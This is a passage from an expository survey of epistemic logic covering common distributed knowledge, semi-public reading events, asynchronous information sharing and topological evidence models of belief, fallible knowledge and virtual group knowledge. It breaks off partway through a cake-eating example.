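The other solution is to add an operator for the missing chains. A statement is common distributed knowledge among several groups, written Cd, if each group has distributed knowledge of it, each group has distributed knowledge that every group does, and so on without end. This means the statement is true in every world that a chain of links can reach, where each link leads to a world that all the members of one of the groups leave open. Cd is the same as D when there is only one group, and the same as common knowledge when there are several groups of one member each.

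After a and b share everything, φ is common knowledge between b and c if and only if, before the sharing, it was common distributed knowledge among the groups {a, b} and {c} that φ would be true afterwards.

In an example from *Learning What Others Know*, exactly one of the facts p, q and r is true, and it is p. Agents a and c know whether r is true, while b and d know whether q is true. All four know this about one another. None of them knows p, but a and b could work it out together, and so could c and d. In every world, each pair can identify the true fact by combining what its members know, so p is common distributed knowledge among the two pairs. If each pair talks in private, p becomes common knowledge among all four, although no information has passed from one pair to the other.

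Private talks within each pair may not make p common knowledge, even if each pair has distributed knowledge of p. In a second example, both pairs have distributed knowledge of p, but a and b cannot tell, even together, whether c and d do. After each pair talks privately, all four know p, but it is not common knowledge.

Baltag and Smets rank the notions from strongest to weakest. Common knowledge among all the members of several groups implies common distributed knowledge among the groups. Common distributed knowledge implies distributed knowledge in each group, which implies distributed knowledge in the combined group.

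### Access to other agents' information

In resolution, everyone who gives information also receives it. *Learning What Others Know* drops this requirement. A reading map assigns to each agent the set of agents whose information she reads, always including herself. After reading, she considers possible exactly the worlds that every agent in that set considered possible before. These events are "semi-public" because it is common knowledge who reads whose information, but not what the information is. The model changes in the same way whether an owner hands over a database or a hacker copies it and publicly boasts about it.

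The earlier example of two coins in a box shows the effect of one-way access. Suppose Bob tells everyone which side of the quarter is up. Alice, who knows which side of the penny is up, and Charles, who knows whether the coins match, can then each work out the rest. Bob cannot, because no one has told him anything new.

A finite list of possible announcements cannot always describe such an event. Suppose that a's only information is a password, which could be any natural number, and that a lets b see it while c looks on. For b, this amounts to hearing "the password is 4071", or whatever the number is. But as far as c can tell, a could have passed on any of infinitely many sentences.

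The reduction axioms extend to reading events. To find what a group will have distributed knowledge of, we combine the information of all the agents its members read. For common distributed knowledge, we do the same for each group on the list. Cd therefore has a reduction axiom for every semi-public event, which C alone did not. Any sequence of reading events is also equivalent to a single reading event, whereas two successive meetings need not be equivalent to any single meeting.

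*Group Knowledge of Hypothetical Values* extends this logic to data such as passwords. A group has distributed knowledge of a value if the value is the same in every world that none of its members can rule out. The logic also includes public announcements, which remove worlds altogether. Predicting their effects requires conditional versions of the group notions, such as common distributed knowledge given some hypothesis.

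Shi (2025), in "Logic of (Common or Distributed)* Knowledge", allows any combination of common and distributed knowledge, including distributed common knowledge. The motivating example is a game with 52 cards. Bob and Carter, who are a team, each hold 25 cards and share one more that both can see. Alice holds the last card. Alice then looks at the shared card, and Bob and Carter look at hers. Her new knowledge combines her own information with what was common knowledge between Bob and Carter, so it was distributed common knowledge. Bob and Carter now have common knowledge of what was common distributed knowledge among the groups {Alice, Bob} and {Alice, Carter}.

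Shi asks whether the team's common knowledge must include everything that Alice knows in any situation like this, and it must. Every link that Alice shares with Bob or Carter is one of Alice's links and also a link for the team's common knowledge. The same is true of chains of such links, because both relations are transitive. So the new relation for the team's common knowledge reaches only worlds that Alice's new relation also reaches. In the card game, Alice can place only two cards, while Bob and Carter can each work out the whole deal by elimination.

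Shi gets the answer from lattice theory, the algebra of operations that behave like "greatest lower bound" and "least upper bound". Intersecting relations behaves like taking a greatest lower bound, and taking the transitive closure of their union behaves like taking a least upper bound. The resulting logic has one reduction axiom that covers all combinations of common and distributed knowledge, so partly overlapping groups no longer need special treatment.

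### Comparing what groups know

A group that has read another's information knows at least as much as the other did, and the language of *Learning What Others Know* can express this directly. A ≼ B means that every world that the members of A all leave open is also one that the members of B all leave open. A stands on the smaller side because it leaves open fewer worlds, or the same ones. The main axioms are:

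- Inclusion: A ≼ B, if B is part of A.
- Additivity: if A ≼ B and A ≼ C, then A knows at least as much as B and C combined.
- Knowledge transfer: if A ≼ B, then A has distributed knowledge of everything that B has distributed knowledge of.

Together, inclusion and knowledge transfer imply Group Monotonicity.

Baltag and Smets use a variant of the box to study what groups know about such comparisons. Everyone hears in advance that the coins do not both show tails. The penny shows tails and the quarter shows heads. Alice sees the penny and infers that the quarter shows heads. Bob sees the quarter but cannot tell which side the penny shows, and Charles knows only that the coins show different sides. So Alice knows more than Bob and more than Charles, but no more than Bob and Charles know together.

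Alice also knows that she knows more than Bob. In S5, a group that knows at least as much as another always has distributed knowledge of this. The less informed group may not know that it is less informed. Bob, for example, thinks both coins may show heads, in which case he and Alice would each know something the other did not. If both coins did show heads, neither would know how their knowledge compared.

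Without negative introspection, someone who knows at least as much as another person may not know that they do. In the second world of the earlier example, Carol and Bob consider the same worlds possible, so Carol knows at least as much as Bob. But she does not know this, because for all she knows they are in the first world, where Bob would know which world they were in and she would not.

### Sharing that outsiders do not notice

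So far, everyone has known who shares with whom. Balbiani and colleagues drop this assumption and introduce the problem by adding a third person, Cath, to the story of Anne and Bill. In their version, all three know from the start that Anne knows p and that Bill knows "if p then q", so they could all infer q without sharing anything. It is safer to suppose, as in the earlier table, that everyone knows only that Anne has learned whether p is true and that Bill has learned whether the conditional is true. Cath has learned neither.

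Now Anne and Bill share their information. In Ågotnes and Wáng's logic, which is synchronous, Cath knows that this has happened. She still does not know whether p is true, but she knows that Bill now knows, and Anne and Bill know that she knows this. In the asynchronous logic, Cath cannot tell whether Anne and Bill have shared anything. If Anne and Cath share next, Bill does not notice.

To keep track of all this, Balbiani and colleagues evaluate sentences at a world together with a history, which is the sequence of groups that have shared so far. Agents can be uncertain about the history as well as about the world. Two rules determine which histories an agent can distinguish:

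- Sharing in which she took no part leaves no trace for her.
- When she takes part, she notices the event and also gains whatever the other participants know about earlier sharing.

After the history "Anne and Bill, then Anne and Cath", for instance, Cath knows that Anne and Bill met, because Anne has told her.

An agent's view of a history is the set of people whose original information she now has. To find it, we start with the agent alone and go through the history backwards. Whenever a group that shared includes anyone already in the set, we add the whole group. For Cath, the second meeting adds Anne and the first adds Bill. For Bill, the second meeting adds nobody and the first adds Anne, so he never receives Cath's information.

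R_G now adds G to the history. D_G φ requires φ to be true for every combination of a world and a history that no member of G can rule out, given what they have all read. The reduction axioms for atoms, negation and conjunction still hold, but the two for distributed knowledge fail.

The case of Cath refutes the axiom for disjoint groups. Before Anne and Bill share, Cath knows that Bill would know whether p is true if they shared. After they share, she doesn't know that Bill knows. A simpler law replaces the axiom. If G and H have no members in common, R_G D_H φ is equivalent to D_H φ, because H's members don't notice that G's members have shared.

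The axiom for overlapping groups fails for a different reason. Suppose a, b and c can together establish that a will not know some fact r immediately after sharing with b. Once a and b have shared, b and c cannot establish that a does not know r, because for all they know, a has since learned r by sharing with a fourth agent, d.

Any number of such unnoticed meetings may have taken place, so what an agent knows after sharing depends on infinitely many possible histories. No finite reduction axiom is available to cover them all, so Balbiani and colleagues use an axiom and a rule instead. If a group knows φ after a given history, the axiom lets us infer what must be true for each history that the group's members cannot distinguish from that one. The rule allows the reverse inference, but only after we have proved the required statement for every one of these histories. It is called infinitary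 because it can have infinitely many premises. They proved that the system is complete, but they do not know whether a finite one exists, or whether every sentence that is valid before any sharing stays valid afterwards.

In another of their examples, four agents share in groups of three: first a, b and c, then b, c and d, then a, b and d. All four agents now have all of the group's original information. This would be common knowledge in the synchronous logic, but in the asynchronous logic, c does not know that a knows that d knows a certain fact p. If a, b and c then share again, c learns this. If all four share at once, it becomes common knowledge that everyone has all the information.

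The two logics differ only on what people know about one another. In both, after the members of a group share everything, each of them knows a plain fact p if and only if the group had distributed knowledge of p beforehand.

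## One agent's evidence, belief and fallible knowledge

In the models described so far, an agent never rules out the actual world, so her information is always true. Ordinary evidence is less reliable, because witnesses make mistakes, instruments fail, and reports contradict each other. People still form beliefs from such evidence, and some of these beliefs seem to be knowledge. To model this, logicians add the agent's pieces of evidence to the possible worlds. They take the rules for combining evidence from topology, a branch of mathematics that grew out of the study of nearness and continuity.

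### Open sets as evidence

We can treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. "P and Q" is then the intersection P ∩ Q, and P implies Q if every world in P is also in Q, written P ⊆ Q. A piece of evidence is likewise the set of worlds that fit it. It supports every proposition it implies, and it is true if it contains the actual world.

*Generic Models for Topological Evidence Logics* (Fernández González, 2018) gives the example of an ornithologist weighing a bird on a scale that may be wrong by up to 10 grams. The bird weighs 509 grams and the scale shows 500, so her evidence is the set of weights between 490 and 510 grams. This evidence supports the proposition that the bird weighs more than 400 grams, but not that it weighs more than 500. If a second reading shows 515 grams, she can combine the two readings to conclude that the bird weighs between 505 and 510 grams, and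 therefore more than 500.

A topology on a set of worlds X is a family of subsets of X, called open sets, that obeys three rules:

- X and the empty set ∅ are open.
- The intersection of finitely many open sets is open.
- The union of any number of open sets is open.

The second rule lets an agent combine pieces of evidence, as the ornithologist did. It covers only finitely many pieces at a time because infinitely many ever finer measurements could single out 509 grams exactly, which no finite number of them could do. The third rule lets different pieces of evidence support a shared conclusion. If one witness accuses the cook and another accuses the gardener, each statement supports the claim that one of the two did it.

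Three more notions are needed:

- The interior of P, written Int P, is the largest open set inside P. A world is in Int P if some open set contains that world and implies P.
- The closure of P, written Cl P, contains every world at which no true evidence rules out P. In other words, every open set that contains such a world overlaps P.
- A set is dense if its closure is the whole of X, which means that it overlaps every non-empty open set.

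If the open sets are an agent's evidence, none of it contradicts a dense set.

### Why true evidence is not enough

In 1944, J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski interpreted the necessity operator of modal logic as the interior of a set. If we read that operator as knowledge, an agent knows P when she has true evidence that supports P. The laws of the interior match the principles of S4. For example, Int P ⊆ P means that nobody knows a falsehood, and Int P = Int(Int P) means that an agent who knows P also knows that she knows it (positive introspection). McKinsey and Tarski proved that S4 is exactly the logic of all topological spaces, and even of the real number line alone.

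Negative introspection fails. Suppose that the open sets represent every measurement the ornithologist could make, however fine, and that the bird weighs exactly 500 grams. She has no true evidence that it weighs more than 500 grams. But every true measurement leaves open slightly higher weights, and if the bird had one of those weights, a finer measurement would give her such evidence. So she has no true evidence that she lacks such evidence.

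A small example from *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief* (van Benthem and Pacuit 2011) shows a more serious problem with the interior reading. There are two worlds, w and v, and p is true only in w. The agent has one piece of evidence for p, the set {w}, and one against it, {v}. If w is actual, {w} is true evidence for p, so on the interior reading she knows p. If v is actual, she knows that p is false. Yet her evidence is the same in both cases and gives her no reason to prefer either side, so it would be odd to say that she believes p, let alone that she knows it.

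In *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge*, Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues had defended the interior reading by arguing that knowledge requires a sound justification as well as a true conclusion. The example suggests that the justification must also stand up to the agent's other evidence.

### From conflicting evidence to consistent belief

Van Benthem and Pacuit had already proposed a way to form beliefs from conflicting evidence. In their models, an agent has a family of evidence sets, any of which may be false and which may contradict one another. The agent need not know which are reliable, but she has no other basis for her beliefs. The models require only that no piece of evidence is empty and that the set of all worlds counts as evidence.

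The agent considers every consistent collection of her evidence to which she can't add more of it without creating an inconsistency. She believes whatever all these maximal collections support, so she can have evidence for something without believing it. In the example with w and v, one maximal collection supports p and the other supports its negation, so she believes neither.

Van Benthem and Pacuit considered only finite models, and their definition can produce inconsistent beliefs in infinite ones. Suppose the worlds are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and for every n the agent has evidence that the actual number is at least n. Any finite part of this evidence is consistent, so all of it together forms the only maximal collection. But no number is at least as large as every n, so the intersection of this collection is empty. Every proposition is trivially true throughout the empty set,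 so the agent believes everything.

In *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence* (2022), Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues avoid this with a revised definition they first presented in 2016. Under it, an agent believes P if she can extend every finite, consistent collection of her evidence to another such collection that supports P. In the example, she believes for each n that the number is at least n, but she believes no contradiction. The two definitions agree when the agent has only finitely many pieces of evidence.

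### Justification, belief and knowledge

The revised definition has a simple topological form. It starts from the agent's basic evidence, which can include observations and testimony but also default assumptions and biases. The open sets are the members of the smallest topology that contains every piece of this evidence.

| Notion | Definition | In topological terms |
|---|---|---|
| Combined evidence | A non-empty intersection of finitely many pieces of basic evidence | A basic open set |
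| Argument for P | A union of pieces of combined evidence that each support P | A non-empty open set inside P |
| Justification for P | An argument for P that is consistent with all the agent's evidence | A dense open set inside P |
| Belief in P | Having a justification for P | Int P is dense |
| Fallible knowledge of P | Having a true justification for P | Int P is dense and contains the actual world |

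Using B for belief and K for fallible knowledge:

- B P is true if and only if there is an open set U ⊆ P with Cl U = X.
- K P is true at w if and only if there is such a set U that also contains w.

It follows that an agent knows P exactly when she believes P and has true evidence for it. This account adds belief to the interior reading's condition.

The letter K no longer means what it did in the possible-worlds models. There, an agent knows whatever is true in every world that her hard evidence leaves open. We can take those worlds to be all of X when there is only one agent, but several agents each need their own partition of the worlds. Baltag and colleagues call knowledge in this earlier sense infallible and think very little qualifies, perhaps only logical truths and what people know by introspection.

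The agent has the same evidence, and therefore the same beliefs, in every world of the model. Her knowledge can vary between worlds because it depends on whether a justification is true.

This account gives no piece of evidence special status. An agent compares even what she sees for herself with the rest of her evidence before believing it, and she may end up believing none of her basic evidence. In this respect the theory resembles coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Unlike the usual versions of coherentism, it gives perception and other direct evidence a role in justification.

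An agent who believes P and believes Q also believes "P and Q". Let U be a justification for P, V a justification for Q, and W any piece of evidence. Since U is dense, W overlaps U. The overlap is a non-empty open set, so it overlaps V, which is also dense. U ∩ V therefore overlaps every piece of evidence, which makes it a justification for "P and Q". If U and V are both true, so is U ∩ V, so the argument also works for knowledge.

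In this theory, agents also believe and know everything that follows from what they believe and know. This is as unrealistic as in the possible-worlds models, and it conflicts with the view of some philosophers that knowledge does not always extend to known consequences. Baltag and colleagues accept it as an idealisation and mention a variant that restricts such inferences by topic. Sedlár's *Non-classical Topological Evidence Logic* (2026) shows how to express the same notion of justification in intuitionistic and relevant logic, which reject some classical inferences. *Knowledge on a Budget* (2026) starts from the same definitions of justification and knowledge.

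### An example with three worlds

Baltag and colleagues illustrate the theory with a story by the philosopher Peter Klein. Loretta works out her federal taxes with great care and correctly concludes that she owes $500. She asks her accountant to check. He finds no errors and means to write "Your return contains no errors", but he leaves out the word "no".

We can describe her situation with three worlds:

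| World | Loretta owes $500 | The letter is accurate | The letter reports errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |

Before she reads the letter, Loretta has two pieces of basic evidence besides the trivial one. Her calculations give her {1, 2}, and her trust in the accountant gives her {2, 3}. Combining them gives {2}. The open sets are therefore ∅, {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The four nonempty sets all contain world 2, so any two of them overlap and all four are dense.

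Loretta therefore has a justification for {2}, and believes that she owes $500 and that the letter is accurate. This combined belief is false, because world 1 is actual. But she also has a true justification, {1, 2}, for believing that she owes $500, so she knows that she does. Her false evidence about the accountant does not prevent this, because knowledge requires only one true justification.

Now suppose somebody falsely tells her that the accountant has correctly found errors and that she does not owe $500. This adds {3} to her evidence. Since {1, 2} and {3} have no world in common, {1, 2} is no longer dense. The only dense open sets are now {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Loretta no longer knows that she owes $500, or even believes it, although her calculations are as good as before. She still falsely believes that the letter is accurate.

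True evidence can have a similar effect. Suppose nobody has told her anything, but she reads the letter and learns that it reports errors, which is the true proposition {1, 3}. Combined with her trust in the accountant, {2, 3}, this gives {3}, which again contradicts {1, 2}. She now has evidence for each of the three worlds separately, because {1, 2} and {1, 3} combine to give {1}. The only dense open set is {1, 2, 3}, so she has only trivial beliefs about the matter.

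### Believing that one knows

The logic of these notions of knowledge and belief was already familiar from work by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, treats belief as subjective certainty. If someone is certain of something in this sense, it seems to her that she knows it. Besides the S4 principles for knowledge, the system has five principles that connect knowledge with belief:

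- Full belief: Bφ → BKφ. Whoever believes something believes that she knows it.
- Knowledge implies belief: Kφ → Bφ.
- Consistency: Bφ → ¬B¬φ. Nobody believes both a statement and its negation.
- Positive introspection of belief: Bφ → KBφ. Whoever believes something knows that she believes it.
- Negative introspection of belief: ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ. Whoever does not believe something knows that she does not.

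Full belief is the most distinctive of these. It does not fit every use of the word "believe", since people also say they believe something when they merely think it likely.

The topological account satisfies this principle. If Loretta believes P, the worlds in which she knows P are exactly those in Int P. Since Int P is itself a dense open set, she also believes that she is in one of those worlds. For example, before any misleading evidence arrives, she believes {2}. She knows {2} only in world 2, so she also believes that she knows it, and both beliefs are false.

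From Stalnaker's principles, we can derive a definition of belief in terms of knowledge:

Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ

In words, an agent believes φ if and only if, for all she knows, she knows φ. Belief is in this sense the possibility of knowledge. The proof has two parts:

1. Suppose that she believes φ. By full belief, she believes that she knows φ. By consistency, she does not believe that she doesn't know φ. Since knowledge implies belief, she does not know that she doesn't know φ.
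2. Suppose that she does not believe φ. By negative introspection of belief, she knows that she doesn't believe it. She can infer that she doesn't know φ, because knowledge implies belief. So she knows that she doesn't know φ.

There is no similar definition of knowledge in terms of belief, because Loretta has the same beliefs in worlds 1 and 2 but knows {2} in world 2 and not in world 1.

Stalnaker took knowledge as the starting point and defined belief from it, whereas Baltag and colleagues derive both from evidence. In their earlier paper, which used the interior reading, Stalnaker's principles held only in extremally disconnected spaces, where the closure of every open set is open. Even the ornithologist's weights do not form such a space, because the closure of the open interval from 490 to 510 grams includes both endpoints and is not open. When knowledge and belief are defined using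 dense open sets, the principles hold in every topological space.

### S4.2 and the limits of introspection

The dense open sets, together with ∅, form a topology. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes point out in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025) that K P is the interior of P in this smaller topology. McKinsey and Tarski's result therefore still applies, so fallible knowledge obeys all the laws of S4.

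It also obeys one more, which turns S4 into the system S4.2:

¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ

The first half of the formula is equivalent to belief, so the axiom means that anyone who believes φ knows that she does not know its negation. This holds because any two justifications overlap, so an agent with a justification for φ cannot also have one for its negation, whichever world is actual. Baltag and colleagues proved that S4.2 is the complete logic of fallible knowledge, and that Stalnaker's system is the complete logic of fallible knowledge and belief together.

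Fallible knowledge lacks negative introspection. In world 1, before the misleading evidence arrives, Loretta does not know {2}. The worlds where she does not know it are 1 and 3, and no non-empty open set lies inside {1, 3}. So she does not know that she doesn't know it, and she believes that she does know it.

Adding negative introspection to Stalnaker's system would have the absurd result that every belief is knowledge, so nobody could believe anything false. The principle implies that if an agent does not know that she doesn't know φ, then she knows φ. In that system, not knowing that she doesn't know φ is the same as believing φ, so believing φ would imply knowing it. Voorbraak's paradox is a similar problem, in which negative introspection makes it impossible for a rational agent to believe wrongly that she knows something.

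So although Loretta knows exactly what she believes, she cannot tell which of her beliefs are knowledge. Her true belief that she owes $500 and her false belief that the letter is accurate seem equally certain to her.

In *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017), Adam Bjorndahl and Aybüke Özgün argue that Stalnaker's principles seem plausible only because "knowledge" shifts between two meanings. It can mean what an agent's present evidence establishes, or what she could come to know from available evidence. After her first reading, the ornithologist knows that the bird weighs more than 500 grams only in the second sense, because that reading does not establish it but a finer measurement would.

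Bjorndahl and Özgün therefore use separate operators for knowledge and knowability. Knowledge obeys S5, knowability obeys S4, and belief keeps its usual logic. This removes the ambiguity but makes knowledge fully introspective, so this notion of knowledge cannot describe Loretta's situation, in which she takes a false belief for knowledge.

### Gettier cases

In 1963, the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

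We can model this with three worlds. In F, Jones owns a Ford. In B, he does not, but Brown is in Barcelona. In N, neither is true. The actual world is B, and Smith's only non-trivial evidence is {F}. This set is dense, so it justifies his belief in {F, B}, which is true. But the largest open set inside {F, B} is {F}, which does not contain the actual world, so his justification is false and he does not know {F, B}.

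Michael Clark responded to Gettier, also in 1963, by requiring that a belief not depend on any false step. This rules out Smith's belief too. Baltag and colleagues interpret Clark's condition as requiring only a true argument, which is weaker than requiring a true justification. After Loretta reads the letter, her calculations are still a true argument, but they no longer count as a justification because they conflict with other evidence she has.

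Other philosophers, including Keith Lehrer and Klein, proposed that knowledge is justified true belief that no new truth would defeat. On the simplest version, a person must keep the belief whatever truth they learn. Smith's belief fails this test, since he would give it up on learning that Jones does not own a Ford. But Loretta's belief that she owes $500 fails too, since she would give it up on learning that the letter reports errors, which it does. If she knew how much she owed before reading the letter, the test is too strict.

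### Misleading evidence

Klein's solution was to ignore misleading defeaters, which undermine a belief only by supporting some falsehood. Baltag and colleagues give an exact definition, on which a proposition is misleading if adding it to an agent's evidence produces a new piece of combined evidence that is false. Given Loretta's trust in the accountant, the letter's content is misleading even though it is true, because it produces {3}, which is false.

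They then prove that an agent knows P if and only if she has an argument for P that is consistent with every proposition that is not misleading. If she knows P, she has a true justification for it. New evidence that is not misleading must be true, so it overlaps that justification at the actual world. Conversely, suppose she has an argument for P that is consistent with everything that is not misleading. The evidence she already has is by definition not misleading, so the argument is consistent with all of it and is therefore a justification. The complete truth about the actual world is never misleading either, and only a true argument is consistent with it, so her justification is true and she knows P.

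Knowledge requires a single argument that survives learning any truth that is not misleading. It is not enough that the belief survives. Suppose that Smith also has evidence that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is not in Barcelona, which is the set {F, N}. Learning that Jones does not own a Ford would now be misleading, because together with {F, N} it would support the false conclusion N. Smith's belief in {F, B} would then survive learning any truth that is not misleading. But if he learned that B is the actual world, {F} would no longer justify the belief, and he would keep it for a new reason. He therefore has no single argument that survives in every case.

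Loretta's story partly answers the objection that knowledge is too easy to lose if a single misleading piece of evidence can destroy it. It is natural to say that she knew what she owed before she read the letter, and stopped knowing it once the letter made her doubt her calculations. People do lose knowledge in this way, so a theory of fallible knowledge should allow it.

The objection is more convincing when the misleading item is weak. The theory gives all evidence the same weight, so a rumour that Loretta does not owe $500 counts as much as her careful calculations. If ten more accountants told her that she owed $500, they would only give her {1, 2}, which she already has. More evidence of this kind could not restore her belief while she still had {3}, because every justification must overlap {3} and nothing that implies {1, 2} does. Baltag and colleagues acknowledge that their models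 ignore how reliable different sources are, and suggest adding probabilities or a ranking of the evidence.

Loretta could also regain her knowledge by discarding evidence, an operation that van Benthem and Pacuit include in their theory. Suppose that after reading the letter she stops trusting the accountant and discards {2, 3}. She still has {1, 2} from her calculations and {1, 3} from the letter, whose intersection is {1}. Every non-empty open set now contains world 1, so {1} is dense as well as true. She again knows that she owes $500, and she also knows that the letter is wrong.

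## Pooling the evidence of several agents

To define what a group knows from its members' evidence, we need models in which several agents have evidence about the same worlds. In *Multi-Agent Topological Evidence Logics*, Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González (2019) explain why it doesn't work to give each agent her own topology and leave the rest of the single-agent theory unchanged.

### Why a topology for each agent is not enough

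In the single-agent theory, an agent has the same beliefs in every world of the model. This is harmless when there is only one agent, but with two agents, neither can be uncertain about what the other believes.

Suppose we add the accountant to Loretta's model and give him his own topology on the same three worlds. Before she reads the letter, Loretta believes in all three worlds that she owes $500. The set of worlds where she believes this is therefore the whole set X, which is open and dense in any topology. So the accountant knows that she believes it, even if he has no evidence about her. Dos Santos Gomes (2025) points out in *Virtual Group Knowledge on Topological Evidence Models* that every belief that any agent holds becomes common knowledge.

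The result is an unwanted law:

¬K_1¬K_1 p → K_2 ¬K_1¬K_1 p

Since ¬K_1¬K_1 p is equivalent to "agent 1 believes p", the law means that agent 2 knows about every belief that agent 1 has.

Adding worlds does not solve the problem by itself. If the accountant is to be unsure what Loretta believes, the model must include worlds where her calculations gave a different result, such as $700. Her evidence in those worlds contradicts her actual evidence. A justification must overlap every open set in the model, so her calculations would no longer justify her belief that she owes $500. But she never got the result of $700, so it should not count against her belief. We need to compare her evidence only with other evidence she has in the same situation.

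### Partitions and local density

The solution is to give each agent a partition of the worlds as well as a topology. According to dos Santos Gomes, this approach comes from Ramírez Abarca's *Topological Models for Group Knowledge and Belief* (2015), the first work to study group knowledge with this kind of evidence model. Fernández González later developed the version described here.

As in S5 models, the cell Π_i(x) contains the worlds that agent i cannot distinguish from world x. It represents her hard evidence at x. Loretta can tell whether her calculations gave $500 or $700, so these possibilities belong to different cells.

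An open set U in agent i's topology is locally dense at x if

Π_i(x) ⊆ Cl_i(U),

where Cl_i is the closure in her topology. This means that U overlaps every non-empty open set inside the cell. Evidence outside the cell no longer matters, so the result of $700 does not undermine Loretta's actual belief. A set is locally dense if it is locally dense at each of its worlds. If an agent has only one cell, local density is the same as density.

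Every cell must be open, because hard evidence is also evidence. This looks restrictive, since we cannot divide the ornithologist's range of weights into two or more open cells. Suppose she could tell with certainty whether the bird weighs more than 500 grams. One cell would contain the weights above 500 grams, and the other would contain 500 grams and all lower weights. The second cell is not open, because every open interval around 500 includes slightly higher weights.

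However, Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González show in *Topological Evidence Logics* that requiring open cells loses no generality. We can start with any partition, measure density inside each cell, and then add the intersection of every open set with every cell to the topology. All the cells become open, and the agents know exactly what they knew before. They also prove that the logic of knowledge for two agents is now just S4.2 for each agent, with no law connecting one agent's knowledge to the other's, so the unwanted law no longer holds.

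### The full model

Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025), in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models*, use the same approach for any finite number of agents. Their models have four parts:

- a set X of worlds
- a partition Π_i of X for each agent i
- a topology τ_i on X for each agent i, in which every cell of Π_i is open
- a valuation, which states which atomic facts hold in which worlds.

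An agent's hard evidence at x is the cell Π_i(x), which is always true at x because it contains x. Each agent needs only one piece of hard evidence, because true propositions cannot contradict one another and she can combine them all into one. Her soft evidence at x consists of the non-empty open sets inside that cell, some of which may be false or conflict with one another.

Agent i believes P at x if some open set inside P is locally dense at x. She has fallible knowledge of P if some such set also contains x. Her evidence is the same throughout each of her cells, so her beliefs are too, and she has hard evidence of what she believes. Other agents may lack hard evidence of her beliefs, because their cells can include worlds where she believes something else.

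The S5 models from earlier are a special case. If the only open sets are the cells and their unions, every true piece of evidence contains the agent's whole cell. Fallible knowledge of a proposition then requires the proposition to be true throughout the cell, which is the usual S5 definition.

### Alice and Bob

An example from *Topological Evidence Logics* has the same four worlds as the model of Anne and Bill. Alice can tell for certain whether q is true. Bob can tell for certain whether "if q then p" is true. This conditional is true in every world except world 3. Both p and q are true in the actual world, world 1.

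| World | Alice's cell | Bob's cell | Worlds in both cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: p true, q true (actual) | {1, 3} | {1, 2, 4} | {1} |
| 2: p true, q false | {2, 4} | {1, 2, 4} | {2, 4} |
| 3: p false, q true | {1, 3} | {3} | {3} |
| 4: p false, q false | {2, 4} | {1, 2, 4} | {2, 4} |

(The paper misprints Alice's second cell as {3, 4}. It should contain the two worlds where q is false.)

Alice also has soft evidence for p, the set {1, 2}. Bob has the same evidence, but he also has soft evidence against p, the set {3, 4}.

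In world 1, Alice can combine {1, 2} with her cell {1, 3} to get {1}. The only non-empty open sets inside her cell are {1} and {1, 3}, and {1} overlaps both. Therefore {1} is a true justification for p, so she knows p. Her knowledge is fallible, because p is false in world 3, which her hard evidence does not rule out. If world 3 were actual, she would have the same evidence and would falsely believe p.

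Bob's evidence against p, restricted to his cell, is {4}. It does not overlap {1, 2}, so neither set is locally dense. He believes neither p nor its negation, so he does not know p.

Now suppose they pool their hard evidence. World 1 is the only world in both their cells, so together they can be certain that p and q are both true. Bob's soft evidence against p no longer matters, because Alice's hard evidence rules out world 4. Their reasoning resembles Anne and Bill's. Alice is certain of q and Bob is certain that if q then p, so together they can infer p.

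### The group's partition and the join topology

In general, the hard evidence of a group I is the intersection of its members' cells:

Π_I(x) = the set of worlds that belong to Π_i(x) for every member i.

These intersections again form a partition, the group's partition Π_I. It is the same construction that defines distributed knowledge in S5 models.

The group's soft evidence comes from the join topology τ_I, the smallest topology that contains all the open sets of every member. To construct it, we intersect one open set from each member, in every possible combination, and then take all unions of the results. A member with nothing relevant to contribute can supply X, which rules out no worlds. Pooling only the members' basic evidence gives the same topology, because each member's basic evidence already generates her topology.

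The join topology can contain evidence that no member has. Suppose Anne and Bill have only soft evidence. Anne has {1, 2}, which supports p, and Bill has {1, 3, 4}, which supports "if p then q". Neither has evidence for q. The join topology contains the intersection of these two sets, {1}, which supports both p and q.

The group's cells are open in the join topology, because each is an intersection of finitely many open cells. The group therefore meets all the model's conditions on an agent. We can treat it as one fictional agent who has all the members' evidence and considers a world possible only if all of them do. As dos Santos Gomes observes, every law of the single-agent theory therefore also holds for groups.

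### What the group has evidence for, believes and knows

We can define the group notions by replacing an individual's partition and topology with the group's. Cl_I is the closure in the join topology.

| Notion | Symbol | True at x if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Hard group evidence for P | [∀]_I P | Π_I(x) ⊆ P |
| True soft group evidence for P | □_I P | some U in τ_I contains x, and U ⊆ P |
| Group belief in P | B_I P | some U in τ_I satisfies U ⊆ P and Π_I(x) ⊆ Cl_I(U) |
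| Virtual group knowledge of P | K_I P | some U in τ_I contains x and satisfies U ⊆ P and Π_I(x) ⊆ Cl_I(U) |

For a group with one member, these are the individual notions, which we write with i instead of I. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes call group knowledge "virtual" because the members may not have it yet but could acquire it by sharing all their evidence.

Hard group evidence for P implies group knowledge of P, since the group's cell can serve as the set U. As with individuals, group knowledge of P is equivalent to group belief in P together with true soft evidence for P. Group belief means that some open set inside P is locally dense at x, and true soft evidence means that some open set inside P contains x. The union of these two sets is an open set inside P with both properties, so it is a true justification for P.

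A story from dos Santos Gomes about three roommates shows how hard and soft evidence interact. The last piece of Bob's chocolate cake is missing. Alice secretly ate it and then left the empty baking tin, surrounded by crumbs, in Charles's room. There are three possible worlds, a, b and c, each named after the person who ate the cake in that world. The actual world is a.

- Alice remembers eating the cake, so her hard evidence is {a}.
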